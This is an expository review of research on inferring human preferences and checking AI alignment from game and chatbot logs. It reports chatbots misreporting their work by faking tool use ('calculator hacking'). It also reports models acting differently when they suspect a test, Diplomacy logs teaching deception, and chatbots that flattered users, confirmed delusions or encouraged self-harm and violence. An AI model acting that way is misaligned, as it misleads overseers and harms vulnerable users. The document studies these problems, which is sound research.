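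Elbert and colleagues support their social interpretation with an earlier laboratory experiment by Ben Weidmann and David Deming, in which people who raised their teams' results tended to do well on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. IQ added no explanatory power. Elbert and colleagues suggest contacting the team players in their data and giving them similar tests. Researchers could also use the same method to study an AI player by measuring how well it plays alone, putting it in many different teams, and checking whether those teams win more often than predicted.

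Caldeira, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Intelligence Outperforms Individual Talent*, studied 31,055 matches of League of Legends, a five-a-side combat game whose publisher offers match data to the public. They concluded that measures of a whole team's play predict the winner better than measures of individual players. But they took those measures, such as gold earned and help given to teammates, from the same matches they were predicting. A team that is already winning earns more gold and has more chances to help, so the measures may partly reflect success rather than what caused it. Measures taken from other matches would avoid this problem.

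### When former rivals share a team

People can also learn to coordinate by playing against each other. In *Competitive Familiarity*, Ching, Forti and Rawley (2024) studied Dota 2, another five-a-side combat game. They used public data on 6.4 million ranked matches from 2011 to 2016, each involving at least one of 4,272 players who had appeared in a professional match. They counted how often each team's members had previously played with and against each other.

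According to the paper, doubling the average number of past meetings as opponents raised a team's chance of winning by 5.03 percentage points, while doubling the number of past games on the same side raised it by 0.93 points.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The two figures come from a model that uses the natural logarithm of each count, so they describe the change in points when a count is multiplied by about 2.7. Doubling the count would give roughly 3.5 and 0.6 points. A note under one of the paper's charts, based on a slightly different model, gives 1.83 and 1.11. Depending on which numbers are right, the figure for a history of rivalry is either more than five times the figure for a history of teamwork or less than twice as large.

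The check on random assignment also has a problem. Ching and colleagues picked one team at random from each match, compared those teams with their opponents and found them similar. But a random pick would make the two groups similar however the teams had formed. Their other checks are more convincing. The result held when they used only matches that groups of friends couldn't enter together, and when they allowed for how often players had met professionals before.

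Their explanation is that opponents watch each other closely, learn each other's habits and can later anticipate each other without talking. A former professional, Su "Super" Peng, told them through an intermediary that competing made it possible to "feel" an opponent's style. Consistent with this, past rivalry helped a little more when a teammate was probably playing on a distant server, where delays and language barriers make talking harder.

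Ching and colleagues mention a laboratory experiment with a contrary result, in which former competitors withheld useful information after joining the same team. Dota 2 players have little reason to do that, because everyone on a winning team gets the same rating increase. The benefit may be smaller where teammates still compete for credit.

The rivals in the study learned to predict each other while wanting opposite outcomes, and this knowledge became helpful only once they shared a goal. Likewise, an AI that learns from logs to predict people would not necessarily share their goals, and could use that ability for or against them.

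### A world about to be deleted

In most games, as in life, people act partly with the future in mind. Tests of the online role-playing game ArcheAge offered a chance to see how players behave when much of that future disappears. Before releasing the game, its Korean publisher, XLGames, ran several test periods for a limited number of players and deleted all characters and their possessions at the end of each one.

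*I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) uses the full logs of the fourth test, obtained from the company. The logs contain 275 million records from 81,174 players over about eleven weeks, ending in February 2012. The title refers to a saying, often credited to Martin Luther, about planting an apple tree even if the world would end tomorrow.

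As the end of the game approached, players mostly stopped completing quests, gaining levels and changing their characters' abilities. Those who stayed to the end also became more sociable. On their last day, they were more likely than usual to send mail, exchange items and form new parties. They also made more items, perhaps because a failed attempt no longer mattered.

Much of people's behavior stayed the same. Kang and colleagues expected people to spend their virtual money before it vanished, but the share they spent hardly changed in the final weeks and may have fallen slightly. The overall mix of activities didn't change dramatically. The mood of public chat, which they estimated from the words people used, didn't get worse, and in one type of guild chat it grew steadily happier.

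The game treats killing a character of one's own race as murder and punishes it. Murders fell from an early peak as a share of fights between players, then rose in the last third of the test. But only 334 players committed any in the final two weeks, and some of them had been killing other players' characters all along.

Players who quit before the end were a useful comparison because they too could ignore any penalty on their last day. Kang and colleagues looked for activities that players did far more than usual that day. Killing other players ranked sixth among these activities for early quitters and 48th for those who stayed, so freedom from punishment can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that people who stayed felt more loyal to the game, which is plausible, though the two groups may have differed from the start.

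The most useful result for inferring preferences is that players stopped leveling up once a higher level would be useless the next day. For many of them, leveling up was probably a means to something else, while talking and playing with others were worth doing for their own sake. Ordinary logs rarely separate means from ends so clearly. In the middle of the test, players spent hours leveling up, and an observer who counted those hours might have concluded that they loved it.

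It is harder to say what the study shows about behavior with lasting consequences. Nobody died, and some players had probably been through one of the three earlier deletions. The deletion also didn't erase every consequence, since players could meet again in the next test or the finished game, and a friendship or bad reputation might carry over. This may be one reason players kept investing in each other after they stopped investing in their characters.

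Kang and colleagues rely on the mapping principle, the idea that people behave in online games much as they do elsewhere. Some evidence supports this. Szell and Thurner found that two friends of the same player in Pardus tended to become friends themselves, as sociologists had long expected of offline groups. But people may form friendships in a game much as they do offline and still treat serious harm differently. Kang and colleagues describe a programming error in World of Warcraft that let a virtual disease spread between players. Some players healed the sick or quarantined themselves, while others spread the disease on purpose and some sold fake cures. Few people would expect the players who spread the disease or sold fake cures to do the same in a real epidemic.

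Logs like these are therefore better evidence about choices where players have something real at stake, such as time, status or companionship, than about choices where the game replaces the real stake with a pretend one.

### People and an AI in Bleeding Edge

*Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (Sharma, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) used a game's logs to compare people directly with an AI. The researchers analyzed about 100,000 games of Bleeding Edge, an Xbox combat game for two teams of four. They had the data because they worked at Microsoft, whose studio Ninja Theory made the game and recorded matches under its license agreement. In the version they studied, teams score by collecting power cells from around the map and carrying them to platforms, while trying to stop the other team from doing the same.

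The AI had 222 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which was small even then. It learned purely by imitation, with no reward for winning. The researchers trained it on video from 57,661 recordings, about 7,900 hours of play, to predict the next button presses and joystick movements. It worked from 128 frames at a time, or about two seconds of play if it used every frame.

The researchers described play in terms of small decisions, because comparing button presses would have revealed little. Each decision has one condition that makes the choice available and another that shows what the player did. For example, the choice to fight or flee arises when the player is moving toward a nearby enemy that has more than half of its health. Dealing damage then counts as fighting, and moving away while the enemy is still fairly close counts as fleeing.

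For every such moment, the researchers calculated how likely each response was over the following steps. Four versions of the fight-or-flee decision gave 36 numbers for each player. An algorithm then used these numbers to place players on a two-dimensional map, with those who had similar habits close together. The researchers made a similar map for whether players headed straight for a goal or wandered away from it. To study teamwork, they measured how far each character was from its teammates and counted anyone beyond a set distance as playing alone.

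The maps covered 123 people and 116 AI runs, all using the same character, Daemon. The people fled more often than they fought, though some were much more aggressive than others. Nearly all the AI runs were timid. People usually headed straight for their goal, while the AI was about as likely to wander off as to go straight there. The difference in teamwork was large for all three characters tested.

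| Character | Time alone, people | Time alone, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Daemon (specializes in damage) | 44% | 74% |
| ZeroCool (specializes in healing) | 31% | 70% |
| Makutu (specializes in protection) | 35% | 70% |

Sharma and colleagues took the differences between people and the AI as evidence that agents like theirs "are not aligned with humans." But the setup described in the appendix is a good reason to doubt the result about teamwork. For each run, the researchers restored a moment from a recorded match and let the AI control one character for one minute. Nobody controlled the other seven characters, and each kept repeating its human player's last action, so a teammate who had been running forward kept running forward.

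The AI therefore had no one to cooperate with. In an ordinary match, teammates look for each other, wait and change direction, but these teammates couldn't. A person in the same situation might also have spent most of the minute alone. The study needed to compare the AI with people playing under those conditions. Without that comparison, the 70 percent figure may reflect the teammates' limits more than the AI's behavior.

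The finding that the AI runs were all alike has a similar weakness. The 116 "AI players" were 116 runs of one model, differing only in their starting points and the randomness in the model's choices, so it isn't surprising that 123 different people varied more. Each person's results also came from at least three full games, while each AI run's came from a single minute. Even the people weren't very consistent. Of 23 people who had often played both Daemon and ZeroCool, 11 switched between a mainly aggressive and a mainly cautious style when they changed characters.

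How well AI agents play in groups can depend heavily on the conditions. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes experiments with groups of language models playing Mafia, a game about finding hidden enemies. The agents played better when they could all speak at once than when they were kept silent, but most of that advantage disappeared when they took turns. If changing who speaks when can affect play this much, replacing every teammate with a dummy surely can too.

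Even with better teammates, this would not test alignment in the sense of pursuing what people want, because it measures only whether an AI behaves like people. An AI that copied human players perfectly, including the ones who abandon their team, could be terrible to play with. People might prefer an AI that always rushed to heal whoever needed it most, even if no human plays that way. Testing for shared goals would require something like the test bed that Encultured AI planned, with real people playing alongside the AI and judging it.

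### What the same game's recordings later produced

In *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation*, Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues (2025) later used the recordings from Bleeding Edge to train a much larger model for a different purpose. Microsoft calls this model Muse. The training data covered about 500,000 sessions, or more than seven years of continuous play, and the largest version of the model has 1.6 billion parameters. Muse predicts both the player's next action and the next picture on the screen, so it can generate video of matches that never took place. The video can remain consistent for up to two minutes.

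Muse is meant to help game designers try out ideas, and the team interviewed 27 game creators to find out what they would need. According to Microsoft's *Introducing Muse*, the researchers had already been collecting gameplay recordings for years, but made little use of them until ChatGPT's release in late 2022 led them to wonder what a similar model could learn from play.

Muse weakens the earlier suggestion that imitation produces uniform behavior. Kanervisto and colleagues compared the mix of controller actions the model generated with the mix in human play. As training went on, the gap shrank until it was close to the gap between two random samples of human play. A bigger model with more data can evidently reproduce much of the variety in people's controller actions.

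But this measure doesn't cover teamwork. A model could press every button as often as people do and still never go back for a teammate. Muse also processes only one second of play at a time, which makes it hard to follow a plan that depends on what a teammate did a minute ago. Muse mainly contributes to game simulation, and the paper doesn't investigate what players want.

### AI that has to work with people

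Meta's Cicero, from 2022, learned from logs how to interact with people. Meta trained it on games and messages from a privately run website for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then move their armies. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes Cicero as connecting its dialogue to strategic plans, so that its messages related to its moves.

*Agent Island* (2026) notes that Diplomacy players' interests partly align and partly conflict. Logs of the game are unusually informative because they show both what players promised and what they did next. The logs contain many broken promises as well as kept ones, so an AI could learn from them how to be a reliable ally or how to deceive one.

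The clearest evidence on whether logs help an AI work with people comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited number of hints to decide what to play. AI agents that practice with copies of themselves can average 24.61 out of a possible 25, but they develop private conventions, so a hint that means "play this card" to one agent may mean nothing to a partner that hasn't trained with it.

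In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built a test of how well AI agents play with humanlike partners. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from a Hanabi website and trained models to imitate the players. Imitation alone produced fragile partners that often lost badly in unfamiliar situations, so the researchers let the models improve through practice while penalizing them for drifting from human play.

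The finished stand-ins chose the same move as the real player 63 percent of the time in two-player games and about 44 percent of the time in three-player games. They also gave hints about as often as people do. The researchers released 3,079 games for others to learn from and kept the rest private, along with the stand-ins, so that nobody could train for the test. These are the average scores of different agents when paired with a stand-in in two-player games:

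| Agent | Human games used in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to partner an imitator of people, using all the data | 101,096 | 22.6 |
| Off-belief learning, a method for playing with unfamiliar partners | None | 21.0 |
| Trained to partner an imitator of people, using the public data | 1,858 | 19.4 |
| Practiced only with itself | None | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the website's conventions explained | None specific to the test | 9.9 |
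| DeepSeek-R1, without them | None specific to the test | 5.4 |
| Imitates people and does nothing else | 1,858 | 2.1 |

Large logs of human games are useful for this kind of coordination but not essential. The same general method scored 19.4 with the public games and 22.6 with all of them, and in three-player games its score rose from 11.9 to 18.8. But off-belief learning, which used no human games, beat every method limited to the public data.

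The comparison may overstate the performance of the agent trained on all the data, because it learned from the same games as the stand-ins it was tested with. The stand-ins also share the conventions of one website, and Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test them with real people. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games and is an early-2025 language model, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

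*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), another Hanabi study, found that the team's final score only weakly predicted how much people liked their AI teammate. Even a high score with real people therefore wouldn't show that they want the AI as a partner.

Work from 2026 has moved toward having people play with or against AI agents and then questioning the players. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against three kinds of AI team. The most successful used a language model to plan and a second system, trained by trial and error, to carry out the plans. It won 25.6 percent of its matches against human teams, and nine of the 15 participants chose it as the most humanlike. They tended to say it adapted to what they did. Still, participants rated none of the three teams above neutral for how human it seemed.

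*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) reports that 12 skilled chess players mistook an AI for a human opponent in 61 percent of trials. The researchers hadn't trained it to copy human moves, yet participants rated it about as humanlike as Maia, a chess program that learned from millions of them. The sample was small, and chess opponents don't need to cooperate. But if the result holds up, an AI can seem human without a large log of human play, so seeming human is an even weaker sign that it has learned what people want.

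*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) uses the same behavioral measures to compare how human players and language agents that try to improve from one game to the next change with practice. This can reveal which habits each group drops and which strategies it discovers, even when their final scores are the same.

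## What have chatbot logs shown about people and about AI?

A game log mostly records what players do, while a chatbot log also includes the AI's full replies and the requests they answered. Researchers can therefore use the same records to study people and to check how an AI behaves toward them. The conversations weren't staged, so the requests presumably come from people's real situations, such as needing to send a landlord a firmer email.

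Chatbot companies mostly use their own language models to read the logs, partly because no team could get through a million conversations and partly to keep employees from seeing users' private messages.

### What the companies count

In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic cataloged the values that Claude's answers express. Anthropic's 2026 follow-up, *Claude's values across models and languages*, compared newer models. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might be weakening users' judgment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT misbehaves and tried to predict the rates for new models.

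| Study | Conversations | Period | Left out | AI that labeled them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 308,210 with Claude, from a sample of 700,000 | A week in February 2025 | Mainly factual conversations | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku |
| Anthropic's follow-up | 309,815 with Claude | Two weeks in May 2026 | Tasks with a single right answer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million with Claude | A week in December 2025 | Anything outside the consumer service | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
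| Williams and colleagues | About 1.3 million with ChatGPT | August 2025 to March 2026 | Enterprise accounts, temporary chats, chats with files, users who don't allow training on their data | GPT-5 Thinking |

The results are hard to compare, partly because people use the chatbots for different things. About 40 percent of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues sampled were about software development, where the problems they were looking for were rare. Those problems were much more common in conversations about relationships. Two chatbots that behaved identically on every subject would still have different overall rates of these problems if one had a larger share of programmers among its users.

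The companies also count different units. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, cite an Anthropic estimate that 2.9 percent of conversations with Claude involve emotional support, advice or companionship, and OpenAI estimates of how many users show signs of mental health problems such as suicidal intentions. Someone who has one desperate conversation and 99 ordinary ones would count as one affected user, even though only 1 percent of their conversations were desperate.

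Even the term "conversation" has no fixed meaning. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), working outside the AI companies, used ChatGPT and Gemini histories that 2,626 Americans chose to share for payment. They split long chats wherever the topic seemed to change, which produced about 395,000 "conversations," and studied the roughly 84,000 about health or money. According to earlier analyses of Microsoft Copilot logs that they cite, people increasingly consult chatbots on these two subjects before making decisions.

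Wang and colleagues took repeated requests and questions about what an answer meant as signs that users were having difficulty. Long answers weren't always harder to follow. A more varied vocabulary was associated with fewer repeated requests when answers were short, but the association weakened as answers got longer. Repetition is an imperfect sign of difficulty, since people also rephrase requests that the chatbot has understood.

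### The values in Claude's answers

Huang and colleagues defined a value as any consideration about what is good or right that seems to guide an answer to a subjective question. For example, if a user complains that their job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests ways to reshape the role, that answer would count as expressing the value "personal agency." The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet identify such values in each conversation, then grouped the results.

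This produced 3,307 different labels. The most common were "helpfulness", which appeared in 23.4 percent of the subjective conversations, "professionalism" in 22.9 percent and "transparency" in 17.4 percent. Other values depended on the subject. Claude tended to express "healthy boundaries" when giving relationship advice and "historical accuracy" when discussing controversial events. It supported the user's own values in about 43 percent of the conversations, steered them toward another perspective in 7 percent and resisted them in 5 percent. In most of the rest, the classifier found no values to respond to. Strong resistance came mostly when users tried to get harmful or explicit material.

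Huang and colleagues borrowed the idea of revealed preference. They inferred Claude's values from the choices it made in its answers, as well as from the values it stated. For users, they counted only values that people stated outright, because they considered inferring more an invasion of privacy. They found no human values in 55 percent of the conversations and no AI values in 1.4 percent, a gap that mostly reflects the different counting rules.

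AI behavior has the same ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found in human behavior. A model that cared about approval could write the same helpful, professional answers as one that cared about the user. Human reviewers thought the labels fitted Claude's answers 98.8 percent of the time, but the labels can't show why Claude gave those answers. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model trained to be helpful may be more likely to find helpfulness in the conversations it reads.

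The rare labels were more useful for checking alignment than the common ones. Values such as "dominance" and "amorality" typically appeared in about one conversation in 10,000, and they clustered around particular tasks. Some of these conversations looked like jailbreaks, in which a user gets around a model's safety training, and the researchers passed them to Anthropic's safety teams. Logs can reveal jailbreaks that a prewritten test misses because its writers didn't think of them.

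According to *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), the 2026 follow-up sampled about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. Equal sampling makes it easier to compare languages, but the averages don't describe typical use. The researchers reduced Claude's values to four main dimensions. The Decoder, a news site, notes that these explain only about 15 percent of the variation that remains after accounting for the task, the topic and the user's values. A Claude model again assigned the labels.

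### Conversations that may weaken users' judgment

Sharma and colleagues studied whether Claude sometimes disempowers people, which they define as leading them to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values. A person's deeper values are rarely clear from a transcript, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, on a scale from none to severe. They also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

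| Risk | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted moral judgment | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

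In the worst cases, Claude told users "CONFIRMED" or "SMOKING GUN" as they described being stalked by relatives or intelligence agencies. Other users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Some of these users later told Claude "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition." Most users who came to believe in conspiracies kept believing in them, and some ended relationships or lost money.

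About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three risks, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, at the rates they found, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs.

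These figures depend on how accurately Claude detects the problem. Claude Haiku first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus rated the rest. More than 95 percent of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a "moderate" that should have been "severe" would still count as within one level. Even a low error rate can also distort the count when the problem is rare. In a sample of 1.5 million, 0.076 percent is 1,140 conversations. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of those 1,140 would be mistakes.

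Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people may regret following Claude's advice without coming back to say so. That's plausible, but false alarms would inflate the figures, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

The researchers also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. The same weakness in user ratings contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The share of rated conversations with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

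### Nineteen delusional spirals

Sharma and colleagues had a very large sample but, for privacy reasons, could look at only one conversation at a time. Moore and colleagues instead collected long chat histories from a few people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically.

The researchers ran a survey from September 2025 to January 2026 in which people could describe their experience and upload their logs. They advertised it publicly and on a private social media site, and found other participants by word of mouth. The Human Line Project, a nonprofit support community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, provided more logs after removing identifying details. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories. The researchers left out logs that were hard to process, weren't in English or showed no evidence of delusions.

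That left 19 people with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 250 conversations each. Only four participants gave any demographic details. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was usually GPT-4o. About half of the logs included a supposed scientific breakthrough, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half included discussions of whether the AI was sentient. One participant came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

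The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes for what users and chatbots did, then cut the list to 28. Examples are a user expressing suicidal thoughts, a chatbot claiming to have feelings and a chatbot dismissing evidence against the user's theory. The team then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it.

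In the logs, more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages contained sycophancy. In 37.5 percent of messages, the chatbots told users that the users or their ideas had grand significance, and in 21.2 percent they implied that they were sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

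Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at a similar point in a conversation. Moore and colleagues suggest that these messages may keep people talking, but people who are becoming attached to a chatbot would probably talk to it longer anyway.

The chatbots handled crises inconsistently. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed them to help in 56.4 percent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. When users expressed violent thoughts about others, the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7 percent of cases and encouraged it in 33.3 percent. Elsewhere, the paper gives 17 percent for encouragement, possibly a mix-up with the discouragement figure. It also gives two different counts, 15 and 19, of participants who expressed romantic interest in a chatbot.

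The researchers checked the AI's labels more openly than most. On a test set of 560 messages, Gemini agreed with the majority of human readers 77.9 percent of the time. For the two most sensitive labels, two people read every message Gemini had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of 133 for violent ones. The results include only the confirmed messages, so they still omit any that Gemini missed.

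None of this shows how common delusional spirals are. Calculating the rate would require knowing how many people use chatbots and how many of them are harmed, and the 19 volunteers are an unknown fraction of those harmed. The study also has no comparison group. Chatbots may flatter other heavy users just as much without harming them, and if so, flattery alone wouldn't explain what happened to these 19.

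Sharma and colleagues' figures cannot provide the missing rate either, because they are for conversations rather than people. A thousand worrying conversations could come from a thousand people who each had one, or from four people like those in the delusion study. Only a company that can link conversations to accounts could tell the difference.

### Models that suspect a test

Developers usually check a new model by putting it in invented situations, such as a coding task where it could cheat. This works only if the model would act the same way with real users, and models increasingly show signs of recognizing tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, said that one model showed awareness of being evaluated 2 percent of the time early in a training run and 20.6 percent of the time later in the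 run.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests. According to Transformer, an AI news site, Apollo found so much of it in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the model's low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment either way.

Real conversations avoid much of this problem because they don't look like tests. Researchers also need them for comparison, to work out whether a model is suspicious because the task is odd or because the surroundings are fake. An odd task would probably make the model suspicious in real use too, so the test is still a fair guide, but fake surroundings may make the test misleading. For the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute collected records of its own staff using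 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

Developers can also compare how often a model mentions being tested in safety evaluations with how often it does so in real use, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes. A large gap suggests that the evaluations are unrealistic, but a small one is only weak evidence that they are realistic, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

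Some developers build tests from past failures. After OpenAI's agents took unwanted actions during internal use, the company paused that use of the model and turned the failures into new evaluations. It reports that models that improved on these evaluations also behaved more safely in practice. Testing for known failures is a sensible way to stop them from recurring, but it can't show how often a new model will fail, or in what new ways.

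### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's more ambitious method is to rerun real conversations with an unreleased model. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing banned sexual content or lying about having used a tool. The share of replies showing each kind became the forecast of how often it would occur after release, which OpenAI could then check by applying the same measurements to real traffic.

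To see whether models could recognize the replays, the researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was real or a test. It labeled 5.4 percent of the real conversations as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that it labeled 5.1 percent of replays as tests. For traditional tests, the figure was at least 98.9 percent, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 also reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62 to 76 percent of traditional alignment tests, compared with 0.12 percent of real conversations.

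This is strong evidence that replays look more natural than traditional tests. But the replays in this comparison continued GPT-5.2's own conversations. In a real forecast, an older model would have written the earlier replies, and the newer model might detect the change in style.

OpenAI reports that across several releases the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. For behaviors whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's usual evaluation uses difficult prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, and it covers only categories of banned content. In those categories, replays got the direction right 92 percent of the time, while the difficult prompts did little better than chance, at 54 percent.

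The method also badly underestimated one behavior. Some models had learned to use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if they had run a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The replays predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but it did so 35.2 times, about 21 times as often. Williams and colleagues attribute the error to differences between the software they used for the replays and the software that runs ChatGPT. They found that if the replays had matched ChatGPT perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since changed the software.

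Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that replays would be more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replays did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. Rates changed substantially in 11 categories, and OpenAI's summary emphasizes that replays did better in 8 of them. The categories with large changes matter most, but a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which ones they are.

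Replays can also reveal misbehavior that nobody thought to look for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search found it when the researchers later replayed conversations with that model. They knew of no other significant new kind of misbehavior in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so the evidence is a single success with a fairly common problem.

Outsiders can use the method with public chat logs, but the forecasts are less accurate. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from the WildChat dataset were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent logs. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9 percent of the time. OpenAI had expected some loss of accuracy, because WildChat is several years old and people who agreed to publish their chats probably avoided sensitive subjects.

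AI agent sessions are harder to replay because agents edit files and send messages, and an unreleased model could do real damage. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the results of these actions, using a copy of the original files and records of past results. Another model, shown a real session and a simulated one, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing.

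OpenAI now uses such replays in its release decisions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor. It also reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning. In the earlier study, the AI graders relied on models' reasoning to detect deception. If they did so here too, some of the drop in flags could come from graders missing misbehavior.

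Very rare failures are beyond the method. If a failure happens with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replays is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A million replayed conversations would have less than a 10 percent chance of producing one example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten a day. OpenAI puts the practical limit for replays at about one failure in 200,000 messages. More replays would lower that limit, but Williams and colleagues point out that old conversations may never trigger a failure that depends on a capability only the new model has. They still recommend deliberately difficult tests for catastrophic risks.

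### After the chat

Chat logs don't record what users do after the conversation, so someone who follows bad medical advice leaves the same record as someone who ignores it, unless they come back and mention it. This matters for alignment because the outcome is often what the person cared about. Someone who asks how to repair a friendship wants the friend back, but the log doesn't show whether the advice worked.

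Some effects also build up too slowly to show in one conversation. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, give the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts. A gradual increase in these mentions over months could be a warning, even though a single one may mean little. They want researchers to follow the same people over time and combine their conversations with established measures of things like loneliness, dependence and well-being.

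Randomized trials can do this, and some have followed chatbot users for three or four weeks, with questionnaires along the way. Unlike logs alone, trials can test whether a chatbot caused a change. But participants know that researchers are recording them and often have to chat on a schedule, so Mitchell and colleagues warn that they may behave differently from people using a chatbot for their own reasons.

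## Whose behavior is missing from the logs?

A researcher can learn about someone from a log only if that person uses the product, lets the researcher have the data, and does the relevant thing on that service instead of a rival one. The record also has to describe only that person. When any of these conditions fails, the data leaves people out or mixes them up with others, and this rarely happens at random.

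Many people are missing from the logs because they don't use the product. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 49 percent of American adults use chatbots, so about half leave no chatbot log. Among users, heavy users account for more of the log. According to Harvard Gazette (2025), about 10 percent of the world's adults were using ChatGPT by July 2025, and people aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages in an analysis that excluded minors.

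The imbalance between jobs is even larger. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compares conversation logs with the American workforce. Computer and mathematical work makes up 3.4 percent of employment but 32 percent of conversations on the consumer version of Claude. For food preparation, the figures are 8.8 percent and 0.7 percent. The conversation figures come from matching each chat to a typical job task, so a biologist who asks for help with code counts toward computing. Some of the gap reflects what people ask about rather than their jobs.

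Some users don't share their records. Voncken (2025) ran a survey on ChatGPT use and invited people to donate their chat histories. The survey drew 93 participants, and 24 people donated. Relying on volunteers can also select for the experience being studied. People in the delusional spirals study, for example, came forward because a chatbot had harmed them.

People also use more than one service. Someone might ask one chatbot about work and another about their marriage, so each company would see only part of what concerns that person. A player who disappears from Xbox's records may have stopped playing games or switched to a PlayStation.

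Finally, some records don't describe one person. Several people can share an internet address in WildChat, while a second account can make one busy person look like two occasional users. Other records may not describe people at all. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found huge spikes in WildChat's later traffic, driven by many prompts that used identical templates for jobs such as translation. These prompts look like bulk requests sent by software, so the paper's main analysis drops everything from September 2024 onward.

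### Why a bigger log may not help

In 1936, the American magazine Literary Digest received more than two million replies to a mail-in poll and predicted that Alf Landon would beat President Franklin Roosevelt in a landslide. Roosevelt won every state but two. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues explain in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* that the replies came mostly from car owners, telephone owners and the magazine's subscribers, groups with too few Roosevelt supporters. Pollsters with much smaller but more representative samples did reasonably well.

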